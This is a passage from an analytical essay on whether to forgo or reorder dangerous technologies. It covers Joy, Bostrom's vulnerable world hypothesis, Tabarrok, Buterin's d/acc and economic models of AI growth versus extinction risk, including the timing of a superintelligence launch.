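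A narrow restriction helps only if it targets the harm. The stem cell rule was narrow, but it sorted cell lines by date, and most of the older lines were contaminated with mouse cells and of little use for treating patients. The Asilomar scientists ranked experiments by how dangerous they thought they were, so they could stop restricting the harmless ones without starting again. Their ranking is some evidence against von Neumann's claim that nobody can separate useful techniques from harmful ones. Biologists did so within a single field, roughly at first and better as they learned more.

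A restriction most needs a condition for ending it when the danger is uncertain. The NIH could relax its rules within a few years because scientists had a way to test them and officials expected to revise them. The FAA acknowledged in 1973 that its rule might change, but it set no standard that a quieter aircraft could meet, and the ban has lasted 53 years. The Montreal Protocol needed no such condition because CFCs will still destroy ozone a hundred years from now.

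People learn only afterwards whether a feared harm was real, so the outcome is a poor test of whether they were right to be cautious. Biologists in 1974 feared recombinant DNA and the German government in 2011 feared nuclear power, and both technologies have done less damage than they expected. The biologists paused for months and used the time to check the risks. Germany already had decades of evidence that coal was more dangerous than nuclear power, but it closed its reactors before its coal plants.

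Six cases are too few to separate these influences properly, and none of them required a government to give up a military advantage to a rival. The Soviet weapons programme saw such an advantage in recombinant DNA and continued its work regardless of Asilomar.

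## Giving up dangerous technologies or changing their order, 2000 to 2023

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Biologists fear mirror bacteria largely because a single escaped cell could multiply. Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, had already based a general case for restraint on self-replication. Joy had co-founded Sun Microsystems, a large computer company, and was its chief scientist, so readers could hardly dismiss him as an enemy of technology. He worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building devices from individual atoms and molecules).

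Joy wrote that a bomb explodes only once, but "one bot can become many". He also thought the new technologies would be harder to guard than nuclear weapons. Building a nuclear bomb took rare materials, secret information and large plants, and monitors could detect the radioactivity from a test. An engineered virus would require little more than knowledge, which people can copy freely. Government laboratories had developed the bomb, but companies were developing the new techniques for profit. Joy called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and expected it to give extreme power to individuals.

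Joy considered defences against these technologies but rejected them. Eric Drexler, who had popularised nanotechnology in the 1980s, had proposed a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy feared that it would attack the biosphere itself, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He thought that shields could not be ready in time, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as going without. He gave little support for the claim about danger. It may be true of self-copying machines, but masks, clean water and most vaccines protect people without comparable danger.

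Joy had ruled out defence, so he saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice. He meant giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge as well as certain products. His model was the American decision in 1969 to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Such weapons were expensive to invent but would be cheap for terrorists to copy, so the United States was safer if nobody invented them.

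Joy admitted that checking compliance would be hard, because forbidden work in these fields closely resembles legitimate work. Inspectors would have to examine companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, and companies would need new protection for their trade secrets. Scientists would take something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. Joy therefore accepted much of von Neumann's claim that useful and harmful techniques lie close together, but thought the danger justified the inspections.

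He thought the breakthrough needed to build "assemblers", machines that could make almost anything, including copies of themselves, was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has made one. His worry about engineered disease has held up better.

### Kurzweil's narrower version

Joy's worries began in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people would soon merge with intelligent robots. In *Promise and Peril*, a reply to Joy's essay, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that self-replicating technologies were dangerous but thought that Joy wanted to give up too much. He argued that nanotechnology was the result of thousands of separate efforts to make things smaller, so no one could cancel it like a single project. If governments banned such a broad field, the work would go underground, the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it, and cancer patients would lose treatments.

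Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up particular capabilities within a field. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, had proposed that nanotechnologists never build a device able to copy itself in the natural environment. Another proposal was to ban replicators that carry their own instructions. Replicators would instead have to get instructions from a secure central computer, which could withhold them. A manufacturer loses little by accepting either rule, because a factory machine has no need to reproduce outdoors. Living cells carry their own instructions, however, so the second rule did not help against the engineered viruses that Kurzweil expected to arrive first.

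He cited the response to computer viruses as evidence that defences could work. People had once feared that these viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, but he put the damage at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefits of computing. He accepted that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but thought this strengthened his case because people would respond far more vigorously to a lethal threat. They probably would, but a vigorous response is not necessarily a fast one. The owner of an infected computer can also wipe it and restore the files, and defenders have learned from thousands of attacks that did little harm.

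Kurzweil also quoted Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with his bombs and wanted to abolish industrial society. Kaczynski argued that technology is a unified system, from which nobody can remove the bad parts and keep the good. Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and risks are deeply entangled but thought Kaczynski was wrong about which are greater. Von Neumann had used the same premise to argue against prohibition. If the premise is true, it is a reason to keep all technology or to abandon all of it, depending on how someone weighs the benefits against the harms.

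### Dyson and Milton

The physicist Freeman Dyson debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001 and published his side of the argument in The New York Review of Books two years later. The organisers had asked him to take an extreme libertarian position to make the debate interesting. He too accepted the dangers, but complained that Joy had ignored how well biologists had handled them, as in the gene-splicing moratorium of the 1970s. He also credited biologists with ending the American germ weapons programme. Matthew Meselson convinced his neighbour and friend Henry Kissinger that the weapons endangered the United States more than any enemy, and Kissinger convinced President Nixon.

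Dyson knew that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty that followed, on a large scale and for nearly twenty years. He still thought the world was far better off with it, because without a treaty nobody would have legal grounds to complain when a secret programme was discovered.

Dyson objected to Joy's proposals to put dangerous knowledge under international control and to stop looking for some of it, which he called censorship. He compared them to the English law that John Milton attacked in *Areopagitica* in 1644, which required printers to get a licence before they published a book. Dyson thought Parliament's fear was reasonable, since differences over doctrine had helped cause wars that killed a great many people. Milton agreed that the state should watch books and punish harmful ones, but only "thereafter", once they had done some damage. Dyson suggested replacing the word "book" with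 "experiment". Milton had also argued that virtue and sin are made of the same matter, so a law that removes one removes the other. Von Neumann said something close to this about techniques three centuries later.

The comparison is weakest on timing. A book does harm only through readers who act on it, and other writers can answer it first, whereas a contagious virus spreads without persuading anyone, and punishing the person who released it doesn't undo the release. Dyson's favourite example also counts against Milton's rule, because the biologists of 1974 stopped their experiments before any had hurt anyone. Dyson could distinguish their self-restraint from censorship, which authorities impose on other people, but American officials soon made the biologists' guidelines a condition of federal money, and he admired the result. He and Joy seem to have disagreed more about who should forbid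 experiments in advance than about whether anyone should.

### The completion conjecture and the order of arrival

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that people could permanently give up a capability while research continued. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) described the "technological completion conjecture", which is that people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease.

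The conjecture is about capabilities because there is often more than one way to get them. For example, if nobody funds the direct route to making viruses to order, someone may find an indirect one, or general improvements in instruments may make the direct route easy enough to need only a tiny effort. Bostrom allowed that the conjecture could be false, because a capability might be possible in principle but too difficult to reach however long people tried, or people might be able to develop it and never do so. He did not claim that people will use everything they learn to do, and he avoided calling the growth of capabilities "progress" because it does not necessarily make things better.

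The conjecture is milder than Ellul's determinism, since it leaves people in charge of the pace and use of technology. It is also almost impossible to refute, because it sets no date. When a country abandons a technology, as Sweden did with its nuclear weapons programme, a believer can always say that the technology has not arrived yet.

If the conjecture is true, a permanent prohibition works only if nearly all research stops. People can still influence which capabilities come first, and Bostrom had proposed in 2002 doing this through differential technological development. He prioritized delaying technologies that threaten human existence and speeding up those that protect against dangers from nature or other technologies.

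An invented example shows how this could help. Suppose some researchers are working on a tool that would let any trained biologist design a pandemic virus. Others are working on a vaccine platform, a standard method that manufacturers could adapt to any new virus within weeks. If nobody intervenes, the tool will arrive in ten years and the platform in fifteen. In each year that the tool exists without the platform, there is a 2 per cent chance that someone releases a designed virus. The chance of at least one release during the five-year gap is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent.

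| Policy | Tool arrives | Platform arrives | Chance of a release before the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 15 | 9.6 per cent |
| Delay the tool by three years | Year 13 | Year 15 | 4.0 per cent |
| Speed up the platform by three years | Year 10 | Year 12 | 4.0 per cent |
| Both | Year 13 | Year 12 | None |

Both technologies arrive under every policy, as the conjecture predicts, and patients get their vaccines no later than they otherwise would. But the example assumes that the platform stops every outbreak. If it stopped only nine in ten, a risk of 0.2 per cent a year would remain, which over fifty years would be about as dangerous as the original five-year gap. Bostrom recognised this limit. Changing the order gives people more time, but it doesn't solve a problem in which attack stays much easier than defence.

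### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considered more drastic measures for dangers of that kind. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thought it was luck that nobody had drawn one yet. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough, other scientists would have found out even if Szilard had kept the secret, and no police force could have confiscated all the glass.

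The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom defined this condition by three features:

- states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something illegal;
- no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake;
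- people's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defined devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He claimed that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but not that it is true.

A black ball could be a technology that puts a weapon in everyone's hands, but it could also be one that gives rival states a strong reason to strike first, or tempts millions of people into slightly harmful acts that add up to a disaster. Its makers might also overlook the danger. In 1954, for example, the designers of the Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

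Bostrom thought that halting all technological development was unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He also thought that persuading would-be destroyers to change their minds would help little, since one or a few might be enough to cause the destruction. He guessed that halving their number would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

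The remaining options were policing and global governance. Bostrom imagined a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He estimated that the system would take less than 1 per cent of world output if it cost about $140 per person each year. Governments might have to build it before the danger appeared, because they could not do so in a few days, but they could keep it largely switched off. A world authority would also have to compel every country to take part and stop countries from using dangerous technologies against one another.

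Bostrom warned that these powers could entrench a despotic government, and he gave no overall verdict on them. But he thought that together they would protect against most vulnerabilities and make it safe to keep developing technology. In effect, people would keep their technology but accept much tighter restraints on themselves. Von Neumann had thought that an authority this broad could exist only after countries had settled their differences. Bostrom noted that one dominant superpower could impose it without general agreement, but other countries with nuclear weapons would have strong reasons to resist.

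Some critics doubted the danger. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, wrote that he had not yet seen data showing that small groups were becoming more destructive, and he worried that extreme cases make bad law. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, another online essay, objects that few people want a global catastrophe. Bostrom would answer that a few are enough. If one person in a million wanted a catastrophe, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide, though most would lack the skill and patience to cause one.

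### Tabarrok's objection

In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) accepted that a black ball might exist but argued that Bostrom's remedy would probably make an existential catastrophe more likely. He pointed out that states caused the events that have come closest to Bostrom's definition of devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's.

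A world state would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reason to crush dissent. It would also have reason to suppress harmless inventions, because new industries create groups with money and ambitions, such as the merchants and manufacturers who emerged under Europe's feudal rulers. It would want the most dangerous technologies for itself. If a narrow group captured the state, no other country would be left to resist. Tabarrok concluded that the state might well cause the permanent stagnation that Bostrom wanted to avoid.

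He instead wanted many people to invent as much as possible, as fast as possible. He thought that almost every dangerous technology has an antidote, and that faster invention shortens the wait for it. In the vaccine example, doubling the speed of all research would bring the tool in year 5 and the platform halfway through year 8. The gap would shrink to two and a half years and the risk to 4.9 per cent, and no one would need to know which technology was dangerous. He even argued that a 50 per cent chance of extinction would be worth taking for a 50 per cent chance of lasting safety, if the only alternative was to stagnate until a natural disaster ended humanity. Jonas would have refused that bet, since he denied that anyone may stake the existence of humanity.

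A reader of the essay replied that an antidote protects no one until people use it. A dangerous technology may do harm if one person uses it once, while a protective one may have to work everywhere and all the time. The Covid pandemic supports the reader's point. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Tabarrok answered that an antidote is, by definition, cheap and powerful enough to counter the danger when both arrive together. The argument holds under that definition, but the definition does not establish how many dangers have such an antidote.

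His own arithmetic also raises a problem for his argument. If people have made about a billion inventions and had even odds of surviving them all, each batch of 100,000 was about 99.993 per cent safe. At the rate he projects for 2200, three billion inventions a year, people would have only a 12 per cent chance of surviving a single year. This is close to an upper limit on the danger, since people would also have survived so far if there were no black balls at all. But if the danger comes with each invention rather than with each year of waiting, inventing faster does not reduce it. Bostrom returned to the question of timing in 2026.

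Other readers complained that Tabarrok treated Bostrom's analysis as a recommendation. Tabarrok admitted that some of his wording was loose, but pointed out that Bostrom wrote in his policy summary that general protection against such inventions would need worldwide surveillance. Both sides were partly right, because the summary is blunter than the paper.

Replying to a reader, Tabarrok said that von Neumann's 1955 essay had been "an inspiration for my piece", though he found its answer unsatisfying. Von Neumann relied on a long sequence of small, correct decisions but didn't say who would make them. Tabarrok also relies on such decisions, but he leaves them to researchers, businesses and charities, who can make up for one another's mistakes because they choose differently. Von Neumann thought the world had become too small and too poorly organised for its technology, and he saw rapid progress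 as part of the problem, while Tabarrok proposed faster progress as the solution.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack. He wanted protection without a world state or the acceleration of all technology. He called the programme "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

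Buterin's examples included better ventilation and air filtering, early detection of outbreaks, vaccines, more secure computers, and ways for the public to check false claims online. He argued that such technologies protect freedom as well as lives, because people who can defend themselves depend less on a powerful government. He cited Switzerland, whose mountains make it easy to defend. Clean air also protects people from a virus no matter who released it, so nobody has to decide in advance who is dangerous.

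At least for air filters, Buterin's programme answers Joy's claim that defences are as dangerous as the threats. The answer is less convincing where a defence can become a weapon. A program that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it first, and a country with a perfect missile shield could attack its neighbours safely. Buterin did not think defence would be enough in every field, and he wanted unusual caution about superintelligent AI, which he regarded as a new kind of mind that might displace humans.

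### Whether changing the order avoids von Neumann's difficulty

Permanently banning the pathogen-design tool requires separating it from useful biology and keeping it separate. Developing the vaccine platform first requires much less, because work on the platform only has to help the platform more than it helps the tool.

Suppose that for every year by which funders speed up the platform, the tool also arrives *s* years sooner. Speeding up the platform by *a* years then shortens the gap by (1 − *s*)*a* years. If *s* is zero, a three-year gain cuts the gap from five years to two and the risk from 9.6 per cent to 4.0 per cent. If *s* is a half, the same gain cuts the gap to three and a half years and the risk to 6.8 per cent. Speeding up the platform reduces the risk as long as *s* is below 1, has no effect when *s* is 1, and increases the risk when *s* is higher. Changing the order in which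 technologies arrive could therefore still work even if von Neumann was right that nobody can fully separate useful techniques from harmful ones.

How well it works depends on the kind of research. Air filters probably have a value of *s* close to zero. Cheaper vaccine manufacturing may have a higher value because, as Tabarrok noted, it could also make pathogens easier to produce. The value could exceed 1 for experiments that make viruses more contagious to prepare for natural outbreaks, because they create the kind of virus people fear.

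The difficulty is estimating *s* before the work begins. Tabarrok observed that nobody could have recognised quantum mechanics as a step towards nuclear war. Bostrom conceded that his principle makes no sense if the colour of each ball is a complete surprise, and suggested imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes a "tech tree" that would show in advance where the dangerous technologies lie. Collingridge would have expected such a tree to fail to predict distant and social effects. It is more plausible for techniques a few steps away. Physicists can already tell, for example, that enriching uranium with lasers might make bombs easier to build.

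Delaying a technology is harder than speeding one up, because it requires other people to cooperate. A government or a charity can pay for air filters without asking its rivals, but it can delay a pathogen-design tool only if everyone able to build one holds back. Bostrom advised researchers not to work on laser enrichment. Tabarrok objected that a ban would stop companies such as General Electric and Hitachi, which want fuel for power stations, while North Korea and Iran would ignore it. This is a real drawback, but a ban could still delay North Korea by years. If the companies never perfect the method, North Korea has no working design to steal and must solve the problems itself. Von Neumann accepted that even a few years of secrecy could be worthwhile, and in the vaccine example five years would be enough.

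## Economic models of growth and catastrophe, 2020 to 2026

The vaccine example included only the chance of a catastrophe. Delaying a technology also delays its benefits, so someone has to decide how much danger those benefits are worth. Since about 2020, several economists have put the benefits and the danger into a single calculation. They convert living standards and deaths into utility, a number for how well off people are, with death counted as zero, and look for the choice that gives the highest utility on average.

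### How long to run a dangerous machine

The simplest version is in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. Jones had argued in 2016 that a society may want to slow its growth as it gets richer, or turn its inventors towards saving lives. In the 2023 model, AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate *g* a year and has a chance *d* each year of killing everybody. Society chooses how many years, *T*, to run it, and if humanity survives, people keep the consumption they have reached. All the growth and danger arrive at once, so *T* measures how far people use AI rather than calendar time.

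The answer depends on how utility rises with consumption. Economists often use logarithmic utility, which rises by the same amount whenever consumption grows by the same percentage. Here that means it rises by *g* a year. If it starts at 6, average utility across all the outcomes is

e^(−*dT*) × (6 + *gT*)

where the first factor is the chance of surviving. One more year of AI adds *g* to utility and brings a chance *d* of losing all of it. Running AI is therefore worthwhile as long as *g* is larger than *d* times utility, and society should stop when utility reaches *g*/*d*. Setting the derivative of the expression to zero gives the same result.

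The starting value of 6 comes from what Americans pay to avoid danger. Economists typically value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

Suppose that consumption grows at a rate *g* of 10 per cent a year and that the annual risk of extinction, *d*, is 1 per cent. Then *g*/*d* is 10, and utility rises from 6 to 10 in 40 years. Over that time consumption grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, whereas American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent, so society accepts a 33 per cent risk of extinction.

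If *d* is 2 per cent, *g*/*d* is only 5. This is less than the utility people already have, so they should never switch the machine on. Jones says both values of *d* are "completely made up", but a range of expert opinion that includes one will easily include the other.

A stranger consequence of logarithmic utility is that a smaller annual danger leads to a larger total risk, because the stopping rule implies that *dT* equals 1 − 6*d*/*g*. With *d* at 0.5 per cent, society runs AI for 140 years and accepts a 50 per cent risk of extinction. As *d* approaches zero, the total risk approaches 63 per cent. Halving the annual danger would make extinction more likely because people would use AI for more than twice as long. Few people would want that, which is a reason to doubt that logarithmic utility describes what they care about.

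### When extra consumption loses value faster

Economists use a number, γ, to describe how quickly extra consumption loses value. With logarithmic utility, γ is 1, and doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. When γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter, and when γ is 3, to an eighth. The table keeps *g* at 10 per cent and *d* at 1 per cent.

| γ | Years of AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk accepted |
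|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27 per cent | 2 per cent |

The fall is so steep because utility now has a ceiling. With γ at 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. People already have 6 of a possible 7 units, and no amount of wealth can add more than one. The strange consequence also largely disappears, because a society with γ at 2 never accepts a total risk above about 5.4 per cent, whatever the annual danger.

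In a second model, Jones replaced the annual danger with a single risk of extinction, which people take when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows at 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate may fall by half, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest risk that would be worth taking.

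| γ | 10 per cent growth | 10 per cent growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 per cent | 57 per cent | 93 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 2 | 4.9 per cent | 29 per cent | 7.1 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 3 | 1.9 per cent | 26.5 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 27 per cent |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth is worth little more than fast growth, but longer lives make a very large difference. This is because extra consumption soon adds little to a person's well-being, while a second century of life is worth nearly as much as the first. Jones writes that lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units".

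Caring more about the future makes people more cautious if AI brings only wealth, but much more willing to take risks if it also lengthens lives. When Jones lowered the discount rate on future utility, the acceptable risk with infinite consumption and γ at 2 fell from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. When AI also lengthened lives, the acceptable risk rose from 30 to 91 per cent. Part of that rise occurs because Jones holds the birth rate constant while fewer people die, so the population grows permanently faster. But even in a simpler example with a fixed number of births a year, doubling lifespans would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent.

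The calculations treat a 10 per cent chance of extinction and the certain death of 10 per cent of the population as equally bad, because each person faces the same odds. Treating extinction as worse, as many people do, would lower the acceptable risks. The calculations also assume that society has no way to make AI safer first. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), Tom Houlden added the option of pausing while safety improves. In August 2025 he reported that the code behind his results on pauses had contained an error, and that with the error corrected, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

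### Adopting slowly while learning about harms

People in Jones's models know how dangerous AI is before they decide. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) model a society that learns over time whether a new technology is harmful. The technology improves quickly, and firms in many sectors can adopt it. In their model, the best course is to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster.

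Suppose an industry earns 100 a year with its old technology. A new one would earn 120 this year and more next year. There is a 10 per cent chance that the new technology is harmful, and everyone will know by next year whether it is. If it is, the harm will be one and a half times what the technology produces, and firms that have already adopted it cannot go back to the old one.

Adopting now gains the industry 20 this year, however fast the technology improves. If the new technology will earn 130 next year, the harmful case leaves early adopters with 130 − 195, or −65, which is 165 worse than the old technology. A tenth of that is 16.5, less than the 20 gained, so adopting now is worth the risk. If the technology will earn 240, the harmful case leaves them with −120, which is 220 worse. A tenth of that is 22, more than the 20 gained, so the industry should wait. Waiting loses it nothing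 next year, because it can adopt the technology then if it has proved safe.

The result reverses if the harm is small, for example only half of what the technology produces, because early adopters of the fast-improving technology would then be better off even in the harmful case. The argument also depends on the damage being hard to undo, which is Collingridge's reason for caution too.

Firms will adopt a technology too quickly if other people bear some of the harm it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman find that applying the same rule to every sector helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports their tentative preference for a tax on machine learning together with limits on its use in particular sectors. These measures slow the use of a technology without limiting research, so they are much less restrictive than the prohibition that von Neumann rejected.

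The economist Joshua Gans has found that in many cases, making firms pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them in advance. Liability doesn't require anyone to identify the harm beforehand, but it is no help against extinction, because no one would survive to sue or be sued. The case for delaying a technology is also weaker when people learn about its harms mainly by using it, as Wildavsky thought they usually do.

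### Growth as a route to safety

Doing without AI would not be perfectly safe, because nuclear weapons and engineered viruses already exist. Any extinction risk from AI therefore has to be weighed against the danger of standing still. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that speeding up all technology together usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the danger for a time.

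One of their two reasons is that people who develop technology faster spend less time at each dangerous level. Suppose a society has to make 100 inventions before it can protect itself, and until then its existing weapons carry a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. Suppose also that haste is dangerous, so each invention carries a risk of 0.05 per cent at one invention a year, rising in proportion to the pace.

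| Inventions a year | Years until safe | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 200 | 35 per cent |
| 1 | 100 | 22 per cent |
| 2 | 50 | 18 per cent |
| 4 | 25 | 22 per cent |
| 8 | 12.5 | 35 per cent |

A society that stopped inventing would be certain to have a catastrophe eventually, but one that invented eight things a year would be no safer than one that invented one thing every two years. In a December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer, while above it they have to choose between faster growth and greater safety.

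Trammell and Aschenbrenner's other reason for being hopeful about growth is that richer people buy more safety. This relies on the same assumption that makes Jones cautious about AI, that the value people place on life rises faster than their consumption. With γ at 2 in Jones's first model, an American whose consumption doubled would value a year of life at 13 years' consumption instead of 6, or over $1 million instead of about $240,000. The danger might therefore rise while a society is inventive but not yet rich, and fall once it can afford precautions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

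However, the curve turns down only if somebody spends money on safety. In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. The 1950s support this objection, since the United States and the Soviet Union both grew richer and built far more bombs. Aschenbrenner had also conceded in an earlier draft that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and research yields less and less.

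The result is also weak evidence about AI, because it concerns speeding up every field equally. A country that slowed AI but kept funding vaccines would change the order in which technologies arrive, as supporters of differential technological development recommend, without choosing stagnation.

### Bostrom on timing superintelligence

Jones found that the prospect of longer lives could justify large risks, and Bostrom (2026) made that prospect central to his argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that superintelligence could cure ageing and disease.

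Bostrom considers only people alive now and assumes they have an average of 40 years left to live. He assumes superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise the average remaining life to about 1,400 years. Launching it today would lengthen the average remaining life as long as the risk of extinction was below 97 per cent, because a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years gives an average of about 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

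These figures compare launching now with never launching, but people could also wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. Another year of waiting lowers the risk at launch, but about one person in 40 dies first. If *m*₀ is the death rate now, *m*₁ the death rate afterwards, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

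If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, people wait until the risk falls to 18.6 per cent. This takes eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent and over nine years if it starts at 50 per cent.

| Risk removed each year | 5 per cent risk at the start | 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
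| 1 per cent | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10 per cent | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 per cent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 per cent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best when the risk is high and safety work is fairly slow. Waiting achieves little if safety work is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is fast.

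Bostrom then varied the assumptions. If people give each future year 3 per cent less weight than the one before, distant centuries count for little and most waits get longer. With a 50 per cent starting risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice changes from launching now to waiting 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is again to launch now. The best wait is somewhat longer if people value their hundredth extra year less than their first.

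Bostrom's more detailed model separates the time before anyone can build superintelligence from the time afterwards. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the system is finished, when researchers can study it. In one case, the starting risk is 20 per cent, the system is five years away, and safety work removes 5 per cent of the risk a year until then. Once the system exists, the rate jumps to 70 per cent a year for about four months, then falls to 25 per cent for a year and slows further after that. The best pause before using the system is then about nine months. If people could also choose when to build it, the best option would be to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years before using it.

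The advice to hurry depends heavily on that burst of safety work. The burst is plausible, since engineers learn more from a real aircraft than from drawings, but nobody has observed it. If some safety problems take a fixed number of years to solve however good the system is, hurrying would take away time needed to solve them. The advice also works only if people who have hurried are then willing to stop. In another version of the model, people test the system and launch only when the results are good. Bostrom notes that these tests are valuable only if decision-makers respond to them.

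He also finds that the best launch date differs between people. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait, so giving their interests extra weight makes the best date earlier. Better medicine would make it later, because fewer people would die during the wait.

Bostrom says none of this supports a particular policy. Nobody controls when superintelligence arrives, and an attempt to delay it could move the work to less careful developers or let computers improve so much that progress is sudden when it resumes. A temporary halt might also become permanent. He is least worried about a leading developer that slows down until its rivals catch up, because such a pause ends by itself.

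### Replies to Bostrom

Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, called the position abhorrent in present circumstances and labelled it accelerationism. The label fits the first half of Bostrom's slogan better than the second. Most other critics objected to counting only people now alive. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that living people want more than long and pleasant lives. For instance, they want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another said that the choice of ethics settled the answer before the modelling began. This reader argued that if earlier generations had reasoned the same way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct.

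Bostrom answered that, all things considered, he did not hold the narrow view himself. He thought it might be part of a better view, so its implications were worth working out, as he had done for future generations in other papers. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in future millennia. His critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

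The critic was right about how much this choice matters. If the aim is for humanity to survive, the danger of waiting is the chance that something else destroys it first, not the 2.5 per cent of people who die each year. Suppose that chance is 0.1 per cent a year and a successful launch removes it, so that in Bostrom's formula *m*₀ is 0.1 per cent and *m*₁ is zero. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and safety work that removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is 29 years instead of eight months, with a launch risk of about 0.9 per cent. But at today's rate about 1.8 billion people would die in those 29 years, and some of them might have lived for centuries. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the same two dangers to humanity. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble even on this measure, and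 he warned that selfish people should accept more risk.

Some readers objected to the model's list of outcomes. One said AI could leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled it, which might be worse than death. If so, the loss from a bad launch is larger than in the model, and people should wait longer. Others said medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity research would be a reason to wait, but thought it had been slow so far.

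### What decides the answer and what people can measure

Economists can measure some of these assumptions. They estimate the value of a year of life from people's choices, such as how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. The same choices give some evidence about γ. In Jones's first model, a 10 per cent rise in consumption raises the money value of a year of life by about 12 per cent if γ is 1, and about 23 per cent if γ is 2. Estimates based on wages tend to be closer to 12 per cent than to 23 per cent.

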